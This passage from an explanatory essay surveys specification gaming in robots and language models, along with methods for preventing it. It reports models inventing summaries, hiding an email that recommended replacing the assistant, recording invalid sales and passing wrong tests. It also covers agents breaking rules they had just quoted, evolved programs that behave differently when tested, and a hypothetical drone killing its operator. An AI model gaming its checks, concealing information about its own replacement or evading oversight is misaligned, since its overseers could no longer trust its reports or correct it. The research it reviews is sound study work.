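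Both LEAF and RoboARCade also kept the agents away from the scoring software. Xie and colleagues ran each agent in an isolated workspace without network access, explicitly to prevent reward hacking. Restricting access is sensible for measuring skill, but it means that a low rate of tampering in these benchmarks would be little evidence of what the same models would do with more access.

### Eight tests without a robot

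Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave language models opportunities to score well by doing something unwanted. None of their eight settings, published in May 2026, was physical:

| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving the link for rating the service more often to friendly customers |
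| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file was empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommended a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy and hard (two settings) | Submitting code that passed every test, including one with a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer because it would score highly |
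| Multiple choice, reward for an action | Choosing a harmful action because it would earn a high reward |

Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. All these models are now old.

In the data entry setting, the model had to summarise three articles, one of which was missing. A scoring script accepted any three answers of 200 to 500 characters, so an invented summary passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the script and made up an article to summarise. A shelving robot that fills three locations with pieces of a book satisfies its checker in a similar way, but Sonnet understood its task and had correctly identified what the script would accept.

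The customer service and email settings are harder to interpret, because they compare two rates and count only a positive difference. For customer service, the measure is

$$\max(0,\ p_{\text{rude}}-p_{\text{friendly}})$$

where each $p$ is the share of conversations in which the model left out the rating link. A model that omitted links at random would still receive a positive score about half the time, so a small score in either setting is weak evidence of gaming.

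To find out what raises the rate of gaming, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. The second model in each pair had received additional reinforcement learning for reasoning, including practice on maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check. It gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

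Part of the rise may come from the later models' greater skill, since some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the complicated settings and so had less opportunity to game them. The later models also wrote more often about features of the task that made gaming possible, although the earlier ones may have considered the same features without writing about them.

More reasoning during the task had a smaller effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more often overall at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model gamed less often at high effort in at least one setting.

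Giving models permission to skip impossible tasks reduced gaming in data entry to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%, but it worked less well for coding. Telling models not to use the particular exploit lowered the average rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The gaming rate in sales fell almost to zero, but the rates in coding fell much less. A robot's owner usually won't know exactly which exploit to forbid, as the researchers did.

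Newer coding agents show similar behaviour. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) examined agents that had to set up software when some required components were missing. Some agents created fake components that passed the setup checks. Forbidding this made it less common but did not stop it, and some agents broke a rule they had just quoted. The samples were small. However, ASPIRE also directs its robots with coding agents, so these results may be more relevant to robots than the office settings suggest.

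### Does understanding the request solve the problem?

Language understanding could help because most of the classic examples depend on information missing from the objective. The Lego arm had no concept of stacking beyond its reward, so only the reward distinguished a lifted brick from a flipped one in training. A language model supplies the missing information, such as that people stack bricks the right way up and that a third of a book is of little use to a reader. It can also apply this information to a new request without anyone listing the exceptions.

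The robot studies offer limited support for this. Misunderstanding caused few of the failures in RoboARCade. When ASPIRE's weaker programs failed, they stalled, dropped things or opened the wrong drawer, and the simulator's check gave them no credit. None of the robot studies discussed here reports a language model deliberately following the letter of an instruction against its obvious purpose.

Dharna and colleagues, however, argue that large general-purpose models have not solved specification gaming and may make it worse, because their new abilities also help them find loopholes. They imagine a household robot that has to minimise visible clutter and does so by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. A model that understands homes well would choose better hiding places.

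The disagreement is about whether gaming comes from misunderstanding the request or from pursuing the score despite understanding it. The data entry case is clearly the second kind, and so are the cases of agents that quoted a rule and then broke it. Better understanding does not fix either case. Training could even encourage such behaviour if it repeatedly rewards whatever passes an automatic check, and the results from the four pairs of models are consistent with that explanation.

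The evidence suggests that understanding language helps robots avoid reading instructions too literally, but does not protect against a flawed checker. The closest evidence from a physical robot is the arm that learned to open the wrong drawer despite being instructed in words. The arm used a policy trained on a faulty judge, so the case does not show a general-purpose model such as Astra or Opus 5.5 deciding to cheat. There is still little direct evidence about whether the gaming seen in office and coding tasks also occurs when these models control robots.

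A checker's scores can change how a model behaves without any retraining. In a RoboARCade experiment, Astra wrote instructions for itself and revised them after seeing how earlier attempts had scored. Its average score on five tasks rose from 53.5% to 72.0%, while the number of attempts that ended in a false report of success barely changed, from 12 of 50 to 13 of 50. Sharma and colleagues report no gaming, and their checks seem to have measured what they intended. With a worse check, the same process could have raised the score without improving how well the tasks were done.

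A robot that is given only the librarian's request would therefore very probably keep the dye-making book whole. The risk returns if the library also gives it the old score, which counts filled locations, and lets it revise its program overnight to raise the score. The model would recognise that cutting the book was wrong, but any program that cut it would still score higher.

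## What the recorded cases share, and how far they can be trusted

The shelving robot is imaginary, but most of the other cases did happen, usually in a simulator. The table compares the main ones. A dash marks information missing from the published accounts.

| Case | Type | What earned the score | What the score left out | Harm | How people noticed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided book | Hypothetical | Locations holding part of the book | Keeping the book whole and in one place | A ruined book | — | Score only the best location |
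| Lego path follower | Physical | Staying on the path | Direction of travel | None reported | — | Extra reward for driving forward |
| Roomba | Physical | Speed without bumper hits | Collisions at the back | — | — | — |
| Draped cloth | Physical | Gripper close to a target point | Where the cloth ended up | None reported | Checking the cloth | Reward based on images |
| Virtual factory worker | Simulated | Risk added up over every step | A limit on repeated near misses | Wasted computing time | Stalled runs | Count only the highest risk |
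| Flipped brick | Simulated | Height of the brick's bottom face | Lifting the brick | None | — | Probably a better measuring point |
| Pushed table | Simulated | Block's position in the room | Keeping the table still | None | A user reported it | — |
| Forced gripper | Probably simulated | Places the box reached | Keeping the gripper shut | None reported | — | — |
| Hovering claw | Simulated | People's choices between clips | Depth | None | — | Lines that showed depth |
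| Wrong drawer | Simulated training, physical trials | An AI judge's estimate of success | Which drawer opened | None reported | A separate count of wrong drawers | Resetting other objects in the judge's images |
| Jittering Ant | Simulated | Forward progress | Realistic contact with the floor | None | Mismatch with the real robot | New contact settings |
| Hip-sliding humanoid | Simulated | Progress, stability, low energy use | Staying upright | None | Almost no foot contact | None needed |
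| Elbow-walking hexapod | Simulated | Distance covered | Staying upright | None | An "impossible" result, then video | — |
| Evolved radio | Physical circuit | A strong, steady output for 2 milliseconds | Generating the signal itself | None | An oscilloscope | — |
| Fusion controller | Physical | Plasma current, position and shape | Mechanical strain | Strain, no reported breakage | Physicists at the machine | Limits on the use of some coils |
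| Soccer robot | Physical | Goals and other soccer rewards | Impacts on the knees | Broken gears | The gears broke | Penalty for high torque |

### Patterns and exceptions

The conditions missing from the scores were usually ones the designers took for granted. A person who has to walk across a room stays upright, and a person who has to stack bricks lifts them, so designers can easily forget to specify these conditions for a program. Lehman and colleagues report similar omissions far from robotics. An evolutionary search for lens designs beat earlier solutions by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Another search, for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

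Gaming did not always pay better than the intended behaviour. Flipping the brick and shuttling along the path were simply easier to learn.

Researchers rarely found the problem from the score alone. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the StarCraft agents' rewards were going up, and that the team thought training was on track until they looked at what the agents were doing. Sometimes a score was suspiciously good. Feldt expected the search for an aircraft brake controller to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately. Some of Krcah's toppling poles scored almost ten times as well as the earlier jumpers, and he learned why only when he watched them.

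Most fixes closed one loophole, which was sometimes not enough. Lehman and colleagues recount how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, programs that copy themselves inside a computer, from evolving to copy faster. Ofria tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, and the organisms began performing the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some escaped deletion. He finally succeeded by comparing each organism with its ancestors while it was running.

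None of the accounts in the table describes specification gaming that damaged a real object or machine. The only physical harm was the strain on the tokamak and the broken knee gears, and both are better classed as side effects. The Roomba may have hit some furniture, but its owner's tweet doesn't mention any damage. The worry that a gaming robot will break things is therefore based more on reasoning about how gaming works, and on closely related failures, than on recorded damage.

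Some cases fit the general pattern poorly. The hip-sliding humanoid answered an open question, the position-only reward for draping a cloth was only a comparison, and training on the faulty drawer judge also raised the rate of genuine success.

### Where the stories come from

Many of these accounts reached a wide audience through three collections. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began the first in April 2018 by merging several existing lists. It started with 30 examples, and anyone could submit more through a form. Her introduction, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Krakovna decides which submissions qualify.

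A full copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Each has a short description and usually a link to an original source, so readers can check it. The sources range from journal articles to a GitHub issue, a tweet and a comment on the discussion site Hacker News. Krakovna thanks Peter Vamplew, who built the Lego robot, for helping to make the descriptions clearer. The work did not include checking the original experiments. Krakovna estimates that the first 50 entries took about ten hours in total.

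Lehman and colleagues sent a call for first-hand accounts to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The people behind each chosen story became co-authors of the paper, so they had to put their names to the published version. This is a safeguard, but most stories still depend on the memory and records of the people who tell them.

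*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, extends the idea to the rest of machine learning. Dharna and colleagues present 26 accounts, of which they count 16 as newly documented and 10 as from the public record. They quote the researchers in block quotations and list each account's source. They also contacted the people involved in some of the public stories to check or add details. They mostly leave out tests staged to see whether a model will deceive or threaten someone, because they want behaviour that surprised people who were working on something else.

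One of the 16 "newly documented" accounts was previously known. It concerns an image-translation program that hid a detailed copy of an aerial photograph inside a street map. A paper had described this in 2017, and the case was already on Krakovna's list.

The collections also overlap, so a story that appears in several of them may rest on one account. At least 14 of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* trace back to the paper by Lehman and colleagues, and six of the 26 stories in *AI Finds A Way* were already on that copy of the list. Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both that paper and *AI Finds A Way*, which Krakovna also co-authored.

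### How many of the entries are real robots

None of the three collections consistently labels its entries as physical or simulated. Their descriptions support these counts:

| Collection | Accounts | Physical robots | Other physical apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | 62 | 2 | 2 circuits |
| Lehman and colleagues | 32 | 2 | 1 circuit |
| Dharna and colleagues | 26 | 0 | 1 circuit and 1 tokamak |

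The two physical robots on Krakovna's list are the Lego path follower and the Roomba. About ten other entries involve something most people would call a robot. Seven of these are simulated, including a four-legged machine that had to carry a ball on its back and instead dropped it into a leg joint, where it could not fall out. It is unclear whether the other three are physical or simulated: the forced gripper, the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball, and an arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm moved in a peculiar way until a classifier gave it a success probability of 1.0, although the object was still in the wrong place.

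By contrast, Lehman and colleagues class the behaviour of the physical robots in their paper as valid. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. Some robots backed into it, and others spun towards it in loops. The looping looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds than the textbook solution and coped better with differences between individual robots. Sara Mitri's group evolved real and simulated robots that searched for food and could signal with a blue light. In some experiments, robots that gained from keeping the food to themselves still lit up on finding it, but drove behind the food, where the others couldn't see the light. Both sets of robots did what the score was meant to encourage, in ways nobody had predicted.

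The curators also disagree about one of the circuits. Adrian Thompson evolved a chip to tell two signals apart. It did so perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on components that were not connected to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues treat this as a valid surprise, while Krakovna's list includes it as specification gaming. Whether it counts as specification gaming depends on whether Thompson wanted a circuit that worked in that room or one that would work anywhere.

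The collections contain just two clear cases of physical robots gaming a specification, one from a conference paper and the other from a tweet. Research papers add two more: the arm that moved its gripper to the right place without draping the cloth, and the arm that opened the wrong drawer. This is much less evidence than readers might expect, given how famous the stories are.

### What a collection can show

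One well-documented case is enough to prove that specification gaming can happen, and if the account includes the score and the behaviour, it also shows how. The evolved radio is such a case, and would remain one however many other circuits behaved properly. When different methods produce similar tricks, as with the elbow-walking hexapod and the hip-sliding humanoid, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm.

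Collections cannot show how often gaming happens. If $N$ projects could have produced a case, a share $p$ of them did, and a share $q$ of those cases were noticed, written up and collected, then the expected number of recorded cases is

$$k=N\,p\,q$$

A collection gives the number of recorded cases, $k$, but almost no information about how many projects there were, how often gaming happened in them, or what share of the cases was recorded. Two recorded cases from 1,000 projects could mean that gaming happened in 0.2% of the projects and every case was recorded, or equally that it happened in 20% and only one case in a hundred was recorded.

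The same problem affects comparisons between physical and simulated cases. Krakovna's list has seven clearly simulated robots and two physical ones, but these counts alone don't show where gaming is more common. That also depends on how many projects of each kind exist and how likely their cases are to reach the list. Real figures for these don't seem to exist, so the following ones are invented. Suppose 50 times as many projects train robots in simulation as on hardware. If cases of both kinds are equally likely to reach the list, gaming is about 14 times as common per project on hardware. If a physical case is ten times as likely to reach the list, because a real robot misbehaving makes a better story, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

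The collections offer weak support for their broader claims, because neither paper counts the searches that found nothing strange. Dharna and colleagues regard inventive and sometimes mischievous behaviour as normal for AI systems. They may be right, and Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers in digital evolution regard such surprises as common knowledge. Lehman's team suggests surveying practitioners as a next step, but notes that a survey would still depend on self-reports.

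Measuring a rate requires repeated attempts at a fixed task, including those where nothing notable happens. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces such a measurement for a language model, made by the evaluation group METR in 2025. The model hacked the reward 80% of the time with the original prompt, and 95% of the time when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The drawer experiment is the closest equivalent for a physical robot, but it covers a single scene, so its rates can't be applied to robots in general.

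### Which failures get recorded

People tend to pass on stories that are funny or alarming. The call for *AI Finds A Way* asked for behaviour that surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and included a sample story to show how surprising submissions should be. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System*, which introduced Krakovna's list to hobbyists, compared the programs to a devious child and called their results "often quite hilarious".

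A boring loophole is unlikely to be remembered, because hardly anyone would make a video of it. In the block-pushing task, for example, the arm earns full reward when the block is within 5 cm of its target. An arm that always stopped the block 4.9 cm short would be exploiting the tolerance, and on a real assembly line that could spoil every part.

Researchers also fix many failures without reporting them, and Lehman and colleagues give several reasons for this. Surprise is subjective, so it fits poorly in scientific writing, and the strange behaviour is usually a distraction from the question under study. Papers also present the final successful experiment as if it were the only one, a convention that reviewers enforce. The published paper on the tokamak controller leaves out the strain on the machine, which became public because Martin Riedmiller mentioned it on a podcast. Companies that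 sell robots probably have even less reason to describe such episodes, so physical cases may be scarce partly because of who does the work on hardware.

### Details that change in retelling

Shortening the account of a case can change its meaning. The summary of the flipped brick omits that the reward was a fixed amount above a threshold, and the list's entry on the simulated bicycle wrongly describes it as circling the goal rather than the starting point. Both mistakes are small, but either could lead someone to the wrong fix.

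Descriptions of the collections can also be inaccurate. Hackaday calls Krakovna's list a set of "scholarly references", although one of its two physical robots comes from a tweet. Longterm Wiki says that the list compiles "hundreds" of "real-world examples", but the copy with entries up to 2021 has 62, most of them from games and simulators. A reader of Krakovna's introduction objected in a comment that "gaming" and "hack" imply a system that knows what its user wants and decides to ignore it. That implication is wrong for the Lego robot, which had no knowledge of what Vamplew wanted.

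A careful collection of cases can also correct misleading accounts. In 2023, the press reported that the language model GPT-4 had hired a person to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers had provided the account on the hiring site, suggested hiring someone and operated the browser. The model did invent the excuse it gave the worker, that it had a vision impairment.

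### The drone test that never took place

The best-known story of a military robot gaming its score has a similar history. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The Society's published summary presented his example as a simulated test. In that account, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. The drone killed the operator and, after its trainers deducted points for that, destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

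News outlets around the world presented the story as a real test. BBC News and the Guardian reported in early June that the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and that Hamilton had told the Society he misspoke and was describing a "thought experiment". The case is therefore hypothetical, though Hamilton added that the outcome was plausible.

The drone story is coherent as a thought experiment. It depends on a score that counts every destroyed site, whether or not the operator approved the strike, so the drone loses points by obeying a refusal. If only approved strikes counted, a drone that killed its operator could never score again. The drone must also be able to attack the operator, and it must either try this during training or have a planner that predicts the effect. A penalty for killing the operator leaves the underlying score unchanged, much as a penalty for each damaged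 book does for the shelving robot. But somebody made the story up to illustrate a mechanism, so it isn't evidence that the mechanism occurs in real drones.

### The chess robot that broke a finger

The other case did happen. On 19 July 2022, at a tournament in Moscow, a chess-playing robot arm gripped its seven-year-old opponent's finger and broke it. Video shows the arm holding the finger for several seconds before adults pull the boy free. He returned to finish the tournament with his hand in a cast.

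The Guardian reported that the robot had just taken one of the boy's pieces when he moved without waiting for the arm to finish. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the Russian news agency TASS that the robot needed time to respond and the boy had hurried. Another chess official said the boy had broken the safety rules. These explanations come from people with an interest in defending the event, and they do not explain why a machine that played against children could close its gripper on a hand with enough force to break a bone.

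Nothing in the reports suggests that the robot gained by gripping the finger. It won no piece and no better position, and no one has described a learning process that rewarded such a move. The game would have been the same if the finger had been unbreakable, so by the test used for the vase and the knee gears, the injury was not specification gaming. It seems to have come from a failure to detect a hand or limit the arm's force, which could also happen in a robot with a perfectly written chess objective.

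## Methods for keeping a robot to the intended task

A limit on gripping force would probably have prevented the injury to the boy's finger in Moscow, regardless of why the chess robot closed its gripper. Designers can also penalise irreversible changes, have the robot treat the written reward only as evidence of what they wanted, screen what it learns, or give it rules in plain language. A mathematical result from 2022 helps explain why designers need such methods and can't just write a slightly better score.

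### Why a nearly correct score is not enough

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can optimise a proxy without any risk of making the true outcome worse. They call two rewards **hackable** if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. Writing $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the two totals, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

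$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

Suppose the library has replaced its faulty sum with a sensible score: 1 for a whole book in a listed location and 0 for anything else. The robot has three policies:

| Policy | Score | Value to the librarian |
|---|---|---|
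| Shelve the whole book | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it on the trolley | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tear it up | 0 | 0 |

The score is the same for the last two policies, but it never reverses the librarian's ranking, so the score and the librarian's values form an unhackable pair. That changes if we include a clumsy policy that shelves the book 20% of the time and tears it up otherwise. Its average score and average value are both 0.2, while leaving every book on the trolley scores 0 but has a value of 0.5. A learning algorithm that moves from the trolley policy to the clumsy one raises the score, but the library loses four books out of five.

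The clumsy policy is stochastic, meaning that it involves chance. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot may use any stochastic policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. The proof relies on the fact that

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The total is therefore linear in these counts. Small changes of policy can shift the counts in every direction the environment permits, so unless both rewards rise in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

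The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. It also covers scores that count something the person doesn't want, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out. Potential-based shaping is safe by this standard because it preserves the ranking. Human labels for a success detector can bring a score closer to the true aim, but a closer score can still be hackable.

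Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds for policies that score close to the best possible and for policies that are nearly deterministic. But for a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always an informative proxy that is unhackable and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

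The designer still has to find an unhackable proxy. In the paper's example, a robot can clean or skip each of three equally valuable rooms, which gives eight policies. A score that counts the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

The definition is strict, since one reversed pair of policies is enough to make a score hackable, even if no learning algorithm would ever encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score is far from certain to lead to hacking. They conclude that designers have to limit the available policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that don't optimise a reward.

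### Hard limits on actions and forces

The most direct way to limit the policies is to remove actions, as DeepMind's team reportedly did with some of the tokamak's coils. A shelving robot without a blade can't cut, and if it has two strong arms, the programmer can also limit how hard they pull.

A **control barrier function** enforces such a limit gradually. It gives each state $s$ a safety margin $h(s)$, which is positive while the robot is safe. Before each step, a program changes the proposed action as little as possible so that

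$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the arms may pull on a book with at most 20 newtons, and $h$ is the unused part of that allowance. At a pull of 10 newtons, with $\alpha=0.2$, the margin may shrink from 10 to 8, so the pull can rise by only 2 newtons in the next step. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these functions as fast to compute and already in use on robot arms. Researchers have recently added them to robots whose models turn images and instructions directly into movements.

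A force limit protects the book only from violent tearing. Once a tear has started, ordinary paper keeps tearing at roughly 1 newton, while lifting a 1.5-kilogram book takes about 15 newtons. A limit low enough to protect a page would therefore stop the robot from shelving the book. The original score counts any part of a book, so one loose page in each location is enough to satisfy it. The limit also does not stop the robot from wedging the book between sections or moving the labels.

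Some dangers are hard to express as a force or a distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to stop a real Franka arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. They trained a world model, which represents each camera image as a list of numbers $z$, on recordings that included successes, random movements and failures. They then trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ on labelled images to give a negative value when the sweets have spilled.

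A bag can be doomed before anything falls out, so the researchers also computed a value that looks ahead:

$$V(z)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\}$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. If $V$ is negative, the model predicts a spill even if the robot takes the safest actions from now on. The robot follows its ordinary policy until $V$ falls close to zero, then switches to the safest available action.

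People operating the physical arm by remote control could grasp, move and pull the bag freely, and the filter corrected motions that would have caused a spill. The filter also made a poor learned policy safer without hindering a good one, and it worked with bags of other colours. The evidence from the remote-control trials is qualitative.

A filter can also be too cautious. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares several filters on a real robot arm. Without a filter, the arm always lifted a bag and spilled it. With a filter that switched abruptly to the safe policy, the arm lifted the bag least but could barely move it along the table. The paper proposes a smoother filter, which needed training data from both the ordinary policy and the safe one.

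The remaining objection is that the filter depends on a learned model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that in unfamiliar scenes the world model may predict a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, so the filter can miss even kinds of failure it was trained on.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, respond by measuring the model's mistakes as the robot works. At each step, their program compares the predicted state with the one inferred from the new camera image. Recent errors set a radius $\rho$ around the next prediction $\hat z$, and the filter uses the worst value inside it:

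$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert\le\rho}V(z)$$

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car hit an obstacle when using the other filters, but the new one detected the growing error and steered it away in time. Cao and Bansal report significantly fewer failures across their simulated and hardware tests, with the robots still completing their tasks. Their mathematical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, which is weaker than guaranteeing safety.

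A page may tear with almost no warning, whereas a slippery floor gives some warning before a crash. To protect books, the filter would also need labelled pictures of torn ones, so somebody would have to think of tearing beforehand.

### Penalties for irreversible change

A penalty for irreversible change is meant to work without a list of forbidden outcomes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general measure of disruption from the reward at each step:

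$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

The function $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from a **baseline** $s'$, such as the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, a robot walks around a vase because the detour is short, but still breaks eggs when someone wants an omelette.

Their measure, **relative reachability**, is the average loss of options:

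$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the robot can get from state $x$ to state $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is the probability of ever getting there. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so the penalty rises.

The divided book exposes a weakness. Suppose that the book, or any piece of it, can be in four places, namely the trolley and the three listed locations. There are 4 arrangements of a whole book, 16 of two pieces and 64 of three, or 84 in total. With a whole book, the robot can still reach all 84, because it can always cut later. The first cut rules out 4 arrangements and the second another 16. If the baseline is what would have happened without the latest action, each cut incurs its penalty once. Applied to the original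 sum, the penalty gives these totals:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Whole book | Two pieces | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.81 | −2.95 |

At a weight of 10, the robot makes a single cut, which ruins the book. It leaves the book whole only when the weight exceeds 21. The first cut carries a small penalty because a whole book has few possible arrangements and the formula counts every arrangement equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, but then someone has to specify that whole books matter, which is what the programmer originally forgot to do. This version doesn't penalize wedging or relabelling, because the robot can undo them.

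The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated several in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares:

- When the baseline was the starting state, the robot took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it, because eating is irreversible.
- When the baseline was a world in which the robot had never acted, the robot rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Without the robot, the vase would have broken.
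- When the penalty considered only whether the robot could return to the baseline, the robot pushed a box into a corner for good. Every irreversible move cost the maximum, so it had no reason to choose a milder one.

Relative reachability avoided all three failures when the baseline was the result of skipping only the latest action. The researchers chose each penalty's weight from eight values, ranging from 0.1 to 300. But they chose it by checking a measure of true performance that the robot couldn't see, and a designer with a reliable measure of that kind would have little need for the penalty.

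Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe further problems in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A robot leaving a house may open the front door and let in wind that will knock over a vase. The step-by-step baseline penalises the robot for the future damage as soon as it opens the door, so closing the door again brings no reward. A penalty on the mass of a factory's waste may favour a small amount of poison over a larger amount of something harmless. Lowering the penalty's weight until the robot starts to work can also fail, because the robot may go straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

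Doing nothing can be dangerous, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of a car on a highway. A robot arm holding a book has the same problem if inaction means switching off its motors, because the baseline then includes dropping the book.

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalty only in gridworlds, and they describe calculating it exactly as intractable in more complex environments. Twenty intact books, each of which can be in any of four places, have about a trillion possible arrangements, and the method compares pairs of arrangements.

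### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) keep the written reward but change how the robot interprets it. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour in them, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence elsewhere.

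Let $\phi$ be a list of measurable features of the robot's behaviour, such as the number of steps on grass. The written reward gives them weights $\tilde w$, while the designer's true weights are $w^*$. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that work well in the training environment $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto e^{\,\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}$$

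Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features that results when a robot follows the written reward in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ now stands for the designer's skill. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible set of true weights:

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{e^{\,\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the probability of $w^*$ before anyone reads the reward. $\tilde Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

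Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. An imaginary designer wants a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt to grass, and writes a reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that optimizes that reward as written may drive through the lava.

The other robot draws samples of possible true weights. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the weight on lava varies between samples. The robot then plans for the worst sample at every step and goes around the lava. In a harder version, the robot still avoided lava with no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings per square. It did less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier's labels are not a weighted sum of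 the sensor readings, which made it harder to infer both the true weights and how uncertain they were.

With the divided book, the result depends on what the robot could do when the programmer tested the score. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities: either the librarian doesn't mind cuts and values every filled location, or each cut costs 5. The programmer could have written the faulty sum or the correct maximum. Setting $\beta=1$ gives:

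| Training robot | Result of the faulty sum | Probability that cuts are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Could only grab and place | Whole book in one place | 50% |
| Could also cut | Three pieces | 0.04% |

In the first row, both formulas produce the same behaviour, so the robot can learn nothing about cuts from the written score. If the library later adds a blade, a cautious robot compares 1 for the whole book with a worst case of $3-2\times5=-7$ for the pieces, and leaves the book intact. In the second row, the robot treats the programmer's mistake as a deliberate choice and becomes almost certain that the librarian accepts cutting. Krakovna and colleagues make the general objection that the method assumes the written reward is right for the training environment.

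Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about these surprises. Finding $\tilde Z$ takes a lot of computation, because it means working out how a robot would behave under many alternative rewards. Their experiments used only gridworlds and rewards that are weighted sums of features.

### Checking an update before learning from it

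Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) screen a robot's experiences instead of reinterpreting its reward. Their method, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, starts with a set of experiences free of reward hacking. From these, the robot learns a model $\hat r$ that predicts the reward for each action and an estimate $Q$ of the rewards that will follow. Together they score a course of action over $n$ steps:

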